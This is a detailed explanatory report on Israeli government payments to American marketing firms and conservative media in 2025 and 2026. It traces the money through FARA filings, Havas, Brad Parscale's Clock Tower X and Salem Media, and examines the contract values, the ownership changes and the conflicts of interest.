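# Israel's paid placements in American conservative media, 2025 to 2026

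## What was reported and how the money reaches American media

Since 2025 the Israeli government has paid American marketing and public relations firms to improve its standing with Americans, and some of the money has gone to conservative media companies. Israelis usually call their country's public diplomacy *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation". Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from papers the firms must file with the US Justice Department, and from the reporters and researchers who read them.

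The spending drew wide attention on 18 July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into it. The article's standfirst, which Libnanews (2026) reproduced, listed "payments to conservative media" and artificial intelligence as Israel's methods. *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports* (Jerusalem Post, 2026) relayed the main figures. Israel had paid US-based firms at least $50 million and had retained at least six of them. At least three dozen people, many of them marketers, had newly registered as foreign agents for Israel, a legal category unrelated to spying. Israel continued hiring after the investigation. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reported that another firm, Starboard, registered days before the November midterm elections for a $500,000 campaign.

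The Journal's finding about payments to conservative media centres on Salem Media, a Christian and conservative radio and podcast company that received more than $500,000 for online advertising. The money passed through a European advertising group and an American contractor, so Ynetnews used the word loosely when its account of the findings described "direct payments to conservative media". Salem and the contractor both say the money was for advertisements, not for anything Salem's hosts said.

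That contractor is Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length and is now also Salem's chief strategy officer. The Journal valued his contract at more than $45 million. *The Eighth Front*, a 2026 paper from the Quincy Institute, puts it at $46.5 million over one year and ranks it as the largest active Israeli contract on the Justice Department's register. The institute is a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy.

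The $45 million contract covers digital advertising and websites as well as AI-written text messages. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026), which drew on a disclosure from May, put the receipts of Parscale's firm at a little over $15 million, although the Jerusalem Post's summary reads as if the firm had already collected the full $45 million. Sparkfire, the company that runs the texts, had received $6.5 million by mid-May, according to Ynetnews. The texts therefore accounted for a large share of the early money but only a small part of the contract's full value.

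Millions of Americans received the texts from senders with names like Emma, Sarah or John, who said they belonged to "Friends for Peace" and asked for views on Israel or Iran. Ynetnews reported that no nonprofit or company by that name appears to exist. Sparkfire says human staff take part in the conversations. Parscale's team also built websites, including Allyvia.org, that are meant to be cited by chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His team claims success but has published no data. For *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, Axios reporters asked ChatGPT a question using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. One query is weak evidence either way, and the Journal found that chatbots sometimes linked to Allyvia.org.

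### The scale of the effort

The placements came as Israel's popularity in the United States was falling steeply. In Pew Research Center surveys, 42% of American adults held an unfavourable view of Israel in 2022, 53% in 2025 and 60% in March 2026. In July 2026, Pew asked about the Israeli people and their government separately, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In that poll, 42% viewed the Israeli people unfavourably and 69% the Israeli government.

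Israel budgeted roughly $730 million for public diplomacy in 2026, up from $150 million the year before, according to the Jerusalem Post. The Quincy Institute puts the 2026 figure at 2.35 billion shekels, which it converts to $750 million. This budget is worldwide, though writers sometimes treat it as the cost of the American campaign. It pays for social media campaigns, grants to civil society groups and trips to Israel, and in 2025 the Foreign Ministry sponsored visitors from 70 countries. The $50 million reported by the Journal would be about 7% of the 2026 budget even if all of it came from that budget, which is unlikely because some of the contracts began in 2025.

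The total on the Justice Department's register is the better measure of spending inside the United States. The Quincy Institute counts more than $100 million from Israeli clients since 2023 and expects the annual figure to triple between 2024 and 2026, which would make Israel the largest spender of any country this year. The Journal printed the same projection, but it came from Quincy researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout and is not an independent estimate. The total also covers more than media work. The institute's list of large Israeli spenders on the register includes the Jewish Agency, whose work includes encouraging Jewish immigration to Israel, and the World Zionist Organization, which spends most of its money on everyday operations.

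### The disclosure law behind the evidence

The register exists because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA. Anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client must register within ten days of becoming an agent, and before starting the work. The law defines political activity broadly, as anything the agent believes or intends will sway American officials, or "any section of the public within the United States", on a question of policy, so an advertising campaign easily qualifies.

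The client, called the "foreign principal" in the law, can also be an organisation that a foreign government directs or largely finances. An American firm therefore cannot avoid the law by taking Israel's money from an advertising company in Frankfurt. American-owned news organisations do not become foreign agents merely by selling advertising space, so almost all the records come from the buyers.

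A firm that takes on a foreign client files two exhibits. Exhibit A identifies the client and the officials the firm deals with, and Exhibit B must include a copy of the contract or the terms of any oral agreement. How much these exhibits reveal depends on how the parties wrote the contract. In its *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* and attached papers, Piro, Inc. (2026) disclosed a $900,000 order for a pilot series of online videos, including $400,000 for production and $100,000 for measuring the results. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a far larger order that June. Each of its seven monthly lines is described as "Digital Advertising", with no outlet, audience or format. The accompanying form describes the order as a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism".

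If a firm names the outlets it paid, it does so in its supplemental statement, a report due every six months that lists the money it received and spent, with dates and recipients. Payments can therefore be disclosed months after they are made. One contractor, Targeted Communications Global, paid The Daily Caller on 13 October 2025, and the Justice Department received the statement listing that payment on 30 June 2026.

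The same statement includes a log of the firm's contacts with journalists. These contacts are relevant because a placement (any appearance of a sponsor's message in an outlet) can come from a successful pitch as well as from a purchase. *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, counted 48 contacts with Fox News and 22 with CNN. The entries are typically just a date and "TV Booking" or "Media Pitch". They are good evidence that the firm tried to get guests and stories on air, but they don't show how often it succeeded.

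Agents must also file the advertisements, articles and emails they distribute for the client, and these informational materials make up most of the record. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists more than thirty such filings by Clock Tower X between late May and early August 2026. One of them, Clock Tower X (2026), is an advertisement with the slogan "Strong allies. Safer America." and a line identifying the State of Israel as the client. Such copies show an advertisement's wording but not where it ran or what the space cost. Some firms file no copies. Targeted Communications Global, for example, ticked "No" on the form when asked whether it had filed any.

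Each employee who works on the account files a short form with their own details, so the number of foreign agents is much higher than the number of firms. FARA forms do not require registrants to report how many people saw an advertisement or whether it changed anyone's mind.

### From ministry to outlet

The money for a typical placement starts in an Israeli ministry and changes hands four or five times before an American outlet receives it.

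**The ministry** decides what to promote and provides the money. For most of this work it is the Foreign Ministry, which Davis Media NY (2025), the marketing company of the Instagram publisher Yoav Davis, named as the client. When asked which officials it dealt with, the company wrote "N/A, conducted through Havas". Targeted Communications Global instead named the Ministry of Tourism, even though it spent the autumn of 2025 booking guests on cable news. The most likely explanation is that the name was left over from an older tourism contract.

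LAPAM, the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, commissions advertising for the ministries. Ministries' transfers to LAPAM stay within the Israeli state, so they don't appear in American filings, but they occasionally appear in Israeli procurement documents. The Quincy Institute found an April 2024 document in which the Foreign Ministry allotted LAPAM more than $300,000 to promote content about Iran.

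**Havas**, a French advertising group, takes LAPAM's orders and hires American firms to carry them out, mostly through its German branch. An employee told the Quincy Institute that Israel "needed a middleman" with creative agencies and media contacts. The relationship began with tourism, and *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (Havas Media Group USA, 2018) includes an August 2014 contract under which Havas planned and bought advertising for the Ministry of Tourism, with LAPAM signing for the ministry. Havas earned 2% of the net price of the media it bought, plus a retainer of 3,000 euros a month. One clause let LAPAM use Havas for its other clients on the same terms, which would have allowed the arrangement to spread to other ministries' campaigns.

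That contract could run for five years at most, so it cannot still be in force, and the orders that Havas gave Clock Tower X and Piro don't state Havas's current commission. Havas's Israeli business has grown, however. According to a tally by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, cited by the Quincy Institute, Havas has received more than $100 million for its Israeli work since 2018.

Piro's papers link the Foreign Ministry, LAPAM, Havas and the American contractor in a single filing. The client is Havas Media Germany "on behalf of" LAPAM, and the officials listed are Guy Getz and Eran Shayovitch. Getz was already LAPAM's contact for Havas in the 2014 contract. According to the Quincy Institute, Shayovitch is chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry and was chosen to lead its enlarged public diplomacy programme.

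Some work bypasses Havas. *Entirely Unaware*, by the blogger feralamerica, reported that Sniper Advertising Services registered directly as the agent of the Tourism and Foreign ministries in June 2026, and that the form names the foreign minister.

**The American contractor** plans the campaign, makes or commissions the material and buys the space. Its dealings with Havas are the best-documented part of the chain because it must disclose both the contract and the money it receives. Targeted Communications Global's *Supplemental Statement* (2026) lists seven payments from Havas Media Germany between late October and the end of December 2025, totaling $9,892,335.58. By the end of March 2026, the firm had paid out about $3.6 million of this, including nearly $2 million to the social media platform X, $40,000 to Breitbart and $7,500 to The Daily Caller. The remaining $6.3 million was fees it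 had kept or money it had not yet spent.

This one statement traces the money from LAPAM to two conservative news sites. A spokesman for The Daily Caller partly confirmed this, telling Responsible Statecraft that the site's records listed the buyer as LAPAM, a name its sales representative did not recognise.

The record is less detailed once the money reaches **subcontractors**. Of the money Clock Tower X received, The Intercept traced about $13 million to Republican digital firms and other allies of Parscale. Just under $5 million of that went to Portman Road Strategies, the firm of Republican strategist Mike Shields, for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. If Portman Road used part of it to buy space in a magazine or on a podcast, Clock Tower X's statement would show only the payment to Portman Road.

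Targeted Communications Global reported paying $500,000 in October 2025 and $250,000 in February 2026 to a supplier it identified only as a "U.S.-Based Consulting Firm". Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute told Responsible Statecraft that the law requires the company to name the firm. Nobody outside the arrangement can say what the $750,000 bought or whether any of it reached a media outlet.

An outlet therefore appears in the record only when a registered contractor pays it directly. Salem appears because Clock Tower X bought the advertising directly from a Salem subsidiary, Salem Media Representatives. The sums known for Salem, Breitbart and The Daily Caller are best read as minimums, and the list of three outlets may well be incomplete.

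## Salem Media

Salem Media is a Christian and conservative broadcaster based in Camarillo, California. Two brothers-in-law, Edward Atsinger and Stuart Epperson, started buying radio stations in the 1970s and combined their holdings in 1986. In a guide for advertisers, Salem Media Group (2024) reported having nearly 100 stations. Salem has since sold several of them and closed its Christian music formats. In autumn 2025, The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging* put the count at 82.

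Salem's remaining stations mostly broadcast talk. Some carry conservative political shows, and others carry sermons and Bible teaching from preachers such as Robert Jeffress and David Jeremiah. Salem also supplies national shows to stations it does not own. Its best-known hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Larry Elder and Scott Jennings, a Republican strategist and CNN commentator who joined in July 2025. Salem also added Alex Marlow, the editor-in-chief of Breitbart, according to *Salem Radio Network Announces New Midday Lineup* (Salem Media, 2025). Breitbart has itself sold advertising to one of Israel's contractors. In May 2026, Salem gave the national morning slot to Larry O'Connor, the editor of its news site Townhall, according to Salem Media (2026).

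Salem's conservative news and opinion sites include Townhall, RedState, PJ Media, Hot Air and Twitchy. Its Christian sites offer Bible translations, daily devotionals and advice on marriage and parenting. Its podcast network, which began in 2021, distributes shows by Dinesh D'Souza, Josh Hammer and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. It also distributes The Charlie Kirk Show, which has continued since Kirk's murder on 10 September 2025. Talkers, a trade publication for talk radio, reported that Kirk's show came third that month in a national podcast ranking by the measurement firm Triton Digital, behind two programmes from the public broadcaster NPR.

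Apart from the Triton ranking, which is an outside measurement, most figures for Salem's reach come from its own sales material and need some caution. In 2024, Salem Media Group claimed 14 million radio listeners, including those of affiliated stations, along with 5.1 million email subscribers and more than 150 million page views a month. A year later, The American Conservative cited company data showing 4 million subscribers and 80 million page views. Some of the drop may come from counting different sites. The totals also overlap, because a person who listens to Hewitt, reads Townhall and subscribes to a newsletter is counted in all three.

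There is little information about who makes up this audience. In a pitch to charities, Salem Media Group said that 53% of its digital audience was 65 or older. The available radio figures come from a study by Nielsen and Edison Research, which Salem publicised in 2014 to persuade advertisers that its listeners were not all elderly and housebound. According to Radio World, the study found that half the listeners to Salem's Christian teaching and talk format were under 55 and 14% were between 18 and 34. These figures are too old to be a good guide to the present audience, and they don't cover Salem's political shows.

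The guide has no breakdown of Salem's audience by denomination or party, so the programmes are the best evidence of its religion and politics. The preachers on Salem's teaching stations are overwhelmingly evangelical Protestants, and the company describes its audience as Christian and conservative.

Most of Salem's digital audience is over 65, which made it an odd match for Israel's first contract with Parscale. The contract required him to tailor at least 80% of the content to Generation Z, roughly people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Kirk's show was popular with young conservatives, but Salem's digital outlets can't have been the main way to reach them. Salem makes more sense for reaching older evangelicals and Republicans.

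### The promise and the purchase

In September 2025 Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, promised to work Israel's messages into Salem's output, which could include anything Salem broadcasts or publishes. A disclosure the following May showed that the firm had bought more than $500,000 of advertising from a Salem subsidiary. Accounts of the Israeli campaign often conflate this purchase with the earlier promise, but no one has shown that it paid for anything other than advertisements.

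Under a $6 million contract that ran to the end of 2025, Havas paid Clock Tower X $1.5 million a month for four months. The American Conservative quoted one of the contract's deliverables as "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". When the contract became public, Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) noted that it was unclear what this integration would look like.

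The contract's Salem clause uses the marketing term "narrative messaging", which could arguably cover a sponsored article on Townhall, a run of banner advertisements or talking points for a radio host. Other parts of the contract are far more specific. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists at least 100 original pieces of content a month, 5,000 variations on them and 50 million paid displays. No published account gives a number for the Salem clause. This vagueness suits a contractor who wants to impress a client with his connections, and it makes it difficult to establish whether he delivered.

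It is also unclear whether the promise still applied after the original contract. The order that Parscale signed in June 2026 does not mention Salem. In the accompanying form's field for a full description of the work, Clock Tower X wrote only "Activities consistent with the registration". That might mean the Salem clause still applies, or it might be a stock phrase.

The evidence for the purchase is firmer. The Intercept found the payments to Salem Media Representatives in a filing by Clock Tower X, almost certainly the supplemental statement dated 18 May 2026 in the U.S. Department of Justice index. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media* is the same article under another headline, so it is not a second confirmation. But Salem and Parscale have since described the money as more than $500,000 of online advertising, and nobody disputes the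 sum.

It is less certain what the money bought. Salem Media Representatives sells national advertising across the company's outlets, and Salem Media Group describes its product as a "tailored multi-media plan". Online advertising at Salem could mean banners on RedState, video commercials, messages to email subscribers or spots in podcasts. Podcast hosts often read out advertisements themselves, and a host who did so for Israel would be speaking for a sponsor, though listeners usually recognise such spots as commercials.

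Salem Media was already naming Israel's Ministry of Tourism as a client in May 2025, four months before Parscale registered. A copy of its website from that month lists the ministry alongside Hillsdale College and the pain-relief brand Relief Factor. Salem's audience is an obvious market for Christian tourism. The later purchase was different because Clock Tower X was working on a political campaign and the buyer was one of Salem's own executives.

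The purchase was small by any relevant comparison. The table takes it as $500,000, the minimum.

| Compared with | Total | Salem purchase as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X's receipts from Havas, by the May 2026 filing | just over $15 million | about 3% |
| Full value of Clock Tower X's contract | $46.5 million | about 1% |
| Salem's digital revenue, 2025 | $88.4 million | about 0.6% |
| Salem's total revenue, 2025 | $212.7 million | about 0.2% |

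The comparison with Salem's revenue is approximate because some of the payments may fall in 2026. The 3% figure could also change, since it dates from when Clock Tower X had received about a third of the contract's value. It excludes any space at Salem that a subcontractor such as Portman Road Strategies may have bought.

Salem received only a small part of the early money. Sparkfire, the company behind the text messages, received more than ten times as much. The Intercept found that Three Tech, a little-known software developer founded in 2024, got close to half a million dollars, about as much as Salem, a national broadcaster with 82 stations. The spending on advertising at Salem does not suggest that the campaign's planners saw it as their main way of reaching Americans.

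Talkers reported that Salem's revenue fell 10.5% in 2025 and that it lost $34.6 million, after a profit of $16.2 million the year before. The company also laid off staff at stations around the country. A company in that position has reason to keep every advertiser happy. But the known Israeli money, half a million dollars, was less than 2% of the year's loss, and a broadcaster seems unlikely to change its output for that amount. Any serious case that Israel gained influence at Salem has to be based on the people involved.

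### Parscale's two jobs

Salem made Parscale its chief strategy officer in January 2025. Salem Media Group (2025) presented him as a digital marketing expert who would contribute to its "mission and digital initiatives", and Parscale talked about new distribution channels and technology. By then he had travelled to Israel to offer the government his services. He registered as Israel's agent on 18 September 2025 and kept both jobs.

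Ashley Evdokimo became Salem's vice-president for communications in September 2025, the month of Parscale's contract, according to The Intercept, which used her LinkedIn profile. A month later, she too registered as a foreign agent for Israel. She also works with Parscale at Campaign Nucleus, his digital strategy company. Communications executives usually deal with the press and a company's public image, so her title does not imply control over programmes, but she may help decide how Salem answers questions about Israel.

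Parscale's work for Israel and Salem creates a conflict of interest that affects both employers, although both registrations are public and FARA does not forbid an agent from holding another job. When Clock Tower X bought advertising from Salem, he was spending Israel's money at a company where he was an executive. Israel has an interest in knowing whether he chose Salem for its audience and paid a fair price, as do Salem's readers and listeners in knowing whether his work for Israel affects what the company publishes.

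Parscale's position as chief strategy officer also raises the question of whether Salem qualifies for FARA's exemption for American news organisations. The exemption applies only while no foreign government, and no agent who has to register for one, determines any of the organisation's policies. Parscale is such an agent, but the public evidence of what he does at Salem is little more than his title and a press release, so it is unclear whether he determines policy in the sense the law intends.

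A written rule keeping Parscale and Evdokimo out of decisions about Israel coverage would resolve much of the concern. In its published replies to reporters, Salem has discussed the hosts rather than any such rule.

### Bannon's objection and Salem's reply

The best-known critic of the arrangement is a fellow conservative, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Ynetnews, citing the Journal's investigation, quoted him asking how "the second-largest conservative talk network" came to be "run by a registered foreign agent". Bannon has a popular podcast and competes with Salem's hosts for listeners.

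Bannon's question overstates Parscale's position. David Santrella was already chief executive when Parscale arrived, and he was still speaking for the company in July 2026. Bannon's ranking of the company is also doubtful. Salem Media Group called itself the third-largest conservative talk broadcaster in the 25 biggest American markets by number of stations, although Bannon may have had a different measure in mind. But a more modest version of his complaint is correct, because a senior executive of a media company signed a contract with a foreign government's representative to put that government's messages into the company's output.

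Santrella replied that Salem's hosts made their careers "by saying exactly what they think, not by reading someone else's script". He and Parscale both said that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. The available record is consistent with this, since the recipients that The Intercept named are a Salem sales subsidiary, digital firms and other companies close to Parscale, not Salem hosts. The filings would not show any payments that those recipients then made to hosts.

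The denial is also narrower than the promise in the contract. An executive could suggest guests, give a producer talking points or ask a website to promote a video without paying any host. Santrella and Parscale have said what the $500,000 was for, but their published replies don't explain what "integration" was supposed to mean, or whether Clock Tower X ever told its client that it had carried it out.

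The hosts' history supports Santrella. Ynetnews noted that many of them were longtime supporters of Israel, and Salem treated such views as a selling point before Parscale registered. Talkers reported that when the company hired the Australian presenter Erin Molan shortly before Kirk's death, its programming chief, Phil Boyce, praised her as "a strong advocate for Israel". Around the same time, Salem and D'Souza released the trailer for *The Dragon's Prophecy*, a film that links the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to biblical battles between the Israelites and the Philistines. It includes an interview with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

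Israel did not need to buy the sympathy of Salem hosts such as Hewitt, as their long careers show. Molan's hiring and the film are weaker evidence that the company already sympathized with Israel, because both came only weeks before the contract and months after Parscale joined.

The American Conservative, a magazine long sceptical of American involvement in the Middle East, suggested that Salem "may have already begun" integrating paid Israeli messages. It pointed to D'Souza and Hammer as prominent pro-Israel voices in a bitter argument among conservatives. D'Souza had written on X that "anti-Israel pundits" did not represent the Republican base, and Hammer had argued in the Daily Mail that critics of Israel on the right could bring down the party's coalition. Neither statement appeared on a Salem outlet. The magazine relied on the contract, which records what Parscale agreed to do, and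 cited no programme or article that his firm had shaped.

The hosts' existing views weaken the accusation that Israel bought their opinions, but they also make any subtler influence very hard to detect. A presenter who has defended Israel for twenty years would have defended it in November 2025 without a contract. The contract might still have changed how often the subject came up, which guests he invited, or whether a critic of Israel got a hearing, and listening to the programme would not be enough to find out.

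Other evidence could settle the question. Emails in which Clock Tower X sent scripts or guest suggestions to Salem's producers would be direct proof, as would a progress report to Havas listing Salem programmes under the integration clause. Researchers with transcripts could also check whether distinctive phrases from Clock Tower X's filed materials appeared on Salem's shows and websites soon afterwards. A few shared slogans would prove little, because supporters of Israel tend to use the same arguments, but long passages of matching text would be much stronger evidence.

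A broader test would measure how often and how favourably Salem's shows discussed Israel before and after September 2025, and compare the change with that at conservative networks where Israel's agents held no executive posts. The comparison would be essential because the war with Iran put Israel in the news everywhere in 2026. None of the reporting on Salem has included such a test, and no document has emerged to show that the editorial integration Parscale promised took place.

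### Who owns Salem

Both changes in Salem's ownership during the period brought in people with political interests. In April 2025 the company made deals with two members of the president's family. The Desk's *Salem Media Group announces partnerships with Trumps* reported that Salem was acquiring 30% of MxM News, a news app from a start-up owned by Donald Trump Jr., and that Lara Trump was taking shares and making a long-term agreement for her podcast. Santrella said both would have "significant ownership stakes", but did not say how large. Salem's shares closed below 50 cents that day.

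WaterStone, a more powerful investor, was already represented on Salem's board. It is the trading name of a nonprofit called The Christian Community Foundation, and it held all of Salem's preferred stock, which gave it the right to choose two directors. One of its choices, Richard von Gnechten, became chairman in August 2025. The Intercept put WaterStone's share of the votes at 49.5%.

On 6 May 2026 WaterStone agreed to buy the rest of Salem for $1.00 a share. Salem Media Group (2026) listed about 31.7 million ordinary shares in its proxy statement, worth roughly $32 million at that price. Israel's contract with Parscale's firm was worth considerably more, though this comparison leaves out Salem's debts and preferred stock.

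WaterStone had its own people on the board, so Salem gave the negotiations to a committee of directors without ties to WaterStone. The sale also needed a majority of the votes cast by shareholders unconnected to the buyer. In August, *Salem Media Q2* (Coats, 2026) reported that shareholders had approved the sale and that the company's quarterly loss had narrowed sharply.

The sale closed on 20 August. Radio & Television Business Report's *Salem Begins Next Chapter as Private Company* (2026) put the premium at about 250% over the price before the announcement, which implies the shares had traded at around 29 cents. WaterStone bought every ordinary share, so Donald Trump Jr. and Lara Trump can no longer be shareholders. The chief financial officer, Evan Masyr, left for the Christian music network K-LOVE, and Salem filled his position from within the company, according to Radio & Television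 Business Report's *Now Private, Salem Media Selects New Finance, Accounting Leaders* (2026).

WaterStone's largest institutional donor is the Hexagon Foundation, a nonprofit led by Tim Dunn. Dunn is a Texas oil billionaire, an evangelical preacher and a major donor to Trump. He also chairs the Christian advisory board of the Israel Allies Foundation, a pro-Israel group. The Intercept reported that Hexagon gave WaterStone $70 million in 2025, more than twice what Salem's ordinary shares cost the following year.

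Dunn and Parscale also founded the Florida branch of a company called Jackson Parker in early 2025. The company later advertised for a communications director to work on "combating anti-Semitism" and public understanding of Israel, and the job included keeping the company compliant with FARA. That suggests Jackson Parker has some part in the Israeli contract, though The Intercept says only that it "appears to be involved".

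These connections show that Salem's new owner depends heavily on Dunn, who supports Israel and has worked with its main American contractor. They do not show that Dunn directed the purchase or that his foundation's gift paid for it. No source has traced Israeli money to the buyout. Dunn has also long supported Israel, so any friendlier line on Israel at Salem under WaterStone could easily come from the owner's convictions.

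Salem may have told its investors little about any of this. One of its financial filings warns that conflict in "Ukraine and Israel" could hurt its business. The same sentence mentions inflation, tariffs and interest rates, and the concern is that a weak economy would make customers advertise less. It does not disclose that Israel was one of those customers. The American Conservative, which found the warning, read too much into it by taking it as a sign that Salem's support for Israel might be at odds with its commercial interests.

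The shareholder letter in the 2026 proxy statement discusses the WaterStone directors' conflict of interest at length but doesn't mention Parscale's work for Israel. An advertiser that provides 0.2% of revenue would not normally need a mention in a company's accounts on size alone. But American accounting standards also call for companies to disclose material dealings with their managers and with firms those managers control, and Clock Tower X is Parscale's firm. It is unclear whether Salem treated the purchase as such a dealing. Since the buyout, the company no longer has public shareholders to report to.

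## The digital advertising budget

The purchase at Salem took about 1% of the money Israel has agreed to pay Clock Tower X. That total, usually given as $46.5 million, seems to be the sum of several agreements made over nine months, although the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) treats it as the value of one contract. About two thirds of it comes from a single order of June 2026.

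### How the contract grew

Clock Tower X drafted its first contract on 27 August 2025, for $6 million over four months. That was ten times the value of Israel's contract with SKDK, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. Responsible Statecraft noted that SKDK withdrew its registration two days later.

On 26 December, days before the first contract expired, Clock Tower X filed an update. Jack Poulson, an independent writer, described it in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, as did Shaw (2026) in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the latest contract at the time consisted of a $6 million lump sum and $3 million for an "advertising budget".

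Clock Tower X's receipts suggest that the rise to $9 million added $9 million to the first $6 million, rather than $3 million. The Intercept found that the firm had received over $15 million from Havas by the time of its May 2026 disclosure, which is almost exactly the two amounts combined.

The order of 2 June 2026 then set the price for April to October at $4.5 million a month, three times the original rate. That comes to $31.5 million over the seven months, or $46.5 million including the $15 million already received.

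| Date | Document | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First contract | $6 million, at $1.5 million a month |
| 26 December 2025 | Updated contract | $9 million, probably on top of the first $6 million |
| 18 May 2026 | Supplemental statement | over $15 million received so far |
| 2 June 2026 | Order for April to October | $31.5 million, at $4.5 million a month |

The parties signed the June order after April and May had ended, so the $15 million could in principle include money for those months. If it included only April, the sum would include $4.5 million twice and the real total would be $42 million. If it included both months, the real total would be $37.5 million.

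An overlap is unlikely, though. Clock Tower X registered on 18 September 2025 and supplemental statements cover six months, so its first statement should have ended in March. The two earlier contracts also account for nearly all of the $15 million, so that figure could not include a further payment of $4.5 million. The published total is probably right, but it combines money received with money ordered. Only later statements can show whether Havas paid the $31.5 million in full.

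### The June order

The June papers describe the $31.5 million inconsistently. The order calls every payment "Digital Advertising". On the accompanying form, which asks for the nature of the agreement and how the firm will perform it, Clock Tower X wrote "Monthly fee for services". Most of an advertising budget normally goes to whoever sells the space, while a fee can also pay for staff, software, subcontractors and profit.

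The previous contract listed its advertising budget separately, and that budget was a third of the total. The same share of the June order would be $10.5 million, but the papers contain no required amount for advertising.

The order doesn't name any outlets, and even a full list of payments might not show which ones ran the advertisements. Advertisers buy much of their online space through automated auctions run by Google and other technology companies, which place advertisements on sites that the targeted readers visit. An advertisement bought this way could appear on Townhall or Breitbart, but the filing would show only a payment to the company that ran the auction.

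Much of the budget may also have gone to social media, where no publisher is involved. Targeted Communications Global, the other Havas contractor whose spending is public, paid X roughly forty times as much as it paid Breitbart and The Daily Caller combined. If Clock Tower X divided its money similarly, conservative publications received very little of the $31.5 million.

In the spring, Parscale told the Washington Examiner that its reporters had not uncovered anything, because his firm's work was "explicitly disclosed in our FARA filings". That is a fair description of the websites, which carry the firm's name and whose articles it files in bulk, but the order he signed a few months later gives the price of the advertising and very little else.

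### The price of 50 million impressions

The 2025 contract was much more specific. It committed Clock Tower X to at least 50 million paid impressions a month, an impression being one display of an advertisement to one user. The average CPM, or price of a thousand impressions, had to be under $2. Fifty million impressions are 50,000 batches of a thousand, so the most they could cost was:

50,000 × $2 = $100,000 a month

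Havas was paying $1.5 million a month, or $6 million over the four-month contract. The promised impressions would have cost no more than $400,000, a fifteenth of that total.

The promised 50 million impressions were a minimum, and the firm may have bought far more. At $2 per thousand, the whole monthly payment would have bought 750 million. Shaw also reported that Parscale's firm was to add matching funds. If it matched Havas dollar for dollar, the promised impressions would have cost about 3% of the combined budget, instead of 7% of Havas's payment alone. The Intercept's account of the firm's finances mentions no such contribution.

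Two dollars is a low price that will buy banners and cheap social media displays, but video commercials on well-known sites usually cost several times more. Because the limit applied to the average, the firm could still have bought some expensive space at an outlet such as Salem and balanced it with many cheap displays. The target was a number of displays, not people, so showing an advertisement ten times to each of five million people would have met it.

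Most of the $1.5 million must therefore have been for other things. The firm had to make the content and the websites aimed at chatbots. According to Responsible Statecraft, it also had to use MarketBrew AI, a program that predicts how search engines will rank a page, and to deliver within 30 days a research report on American culture, demographics and sentiment.

None of these items has a published price, so the gap between the fee and the cost of the impressions does not prove that Israel overpaid. Producing the contract's 100 original pieces a month would take a sizeable staff, and Piro, another of Havas's American contractors, budgeted $400,000 to produce a single pilot series.

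The largest known expense was Sparkfire's text messages, which took about 40% of what Clock Tower X had received, by The Intercept's figures. Yet neither Responsible Statecraft's summary of the first contract nor the Washington Examiner's mentions text messages. Either the later $9 million contract added them, or Parscale chose them to meet broader goals. According to the Washington Examiner, the contract made "sentiment movement" among the people reached one measure of the firm's performance. A contractor has far more chance to claim such movement from a text conversation than from a banner ad.

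### Mike Shields and Convergence Media

The next largest known payment, just under $5 million, went to Portman Road Strategies. Mike Shields, who runs it, is a former chief of staff of the Republican National Committee and advised Kevin McCarthy, the former House speaker. The Intercept reported that he and Parscale regularly recommended each other's services during Trump's first term, and that Parscale persuaded several Republican campaigns, including Ron DeSantis's in Florida, to hire Shields's main company, Convergence Media.

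Portman Road's work included media placement (choosing and buying advertising space), so if Clock Tower X's early money reached conservative outlets other than Salem, it most likely went through Portman Road. But the published figure of $5 million also covers polling and consulting, so advertisements could account for most of it or less than half.

Convergence Media also supplies most of Clock Tower X's team. In May 2026, 14 of the 18 members were on Convergence's staff. The Washington Examiner had earlier written of "scores" of Convergence subcontractors, which is hard to reconcile with a team of 18. The team has probably grown since May. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists seven more individual registration forms between late May and the end of July, five of them filed in July, after Havas tripled the monthly rate.

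Shields appears to have registered as a foreign agent himself. *Clock Tower X LLC*, an activist index by DanksterIntel, links to a form filed in the name of Michael Shields in October 2025, though the index gets some details of the contracts wrong.

Clock Tower X is thus partly a vehicle for an existing Republican campaign business. Israel benefits from the experience of Shields's staff, who have spent years advertising to conservative voters. But Portman Road conducts polls as well as placing advertisements, and polls are the obvious way to measure sentiment. It is unclear whose polls Israel relies on. If it relies on Portman Road's, the company paid to place the advertising is also assessing whether it worked.

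### What the advertising says

The materials Clock Tower X filed show how Israel's message to Americans changed. *Feeding You Fiction*, a Clock Tower X web page from November 2025, began, "The press isn't telling the truth about Gaza," and accused news outlets of amplifying Hamas's lies. A form at the bottom collected names, email addresses and phone numbers, a common way to build a mailing list.

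The firm's websites began covering more topics after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Within days, Shaw reported, they were publishing articles that said Iranians had celebrated the strikes and others that linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party.

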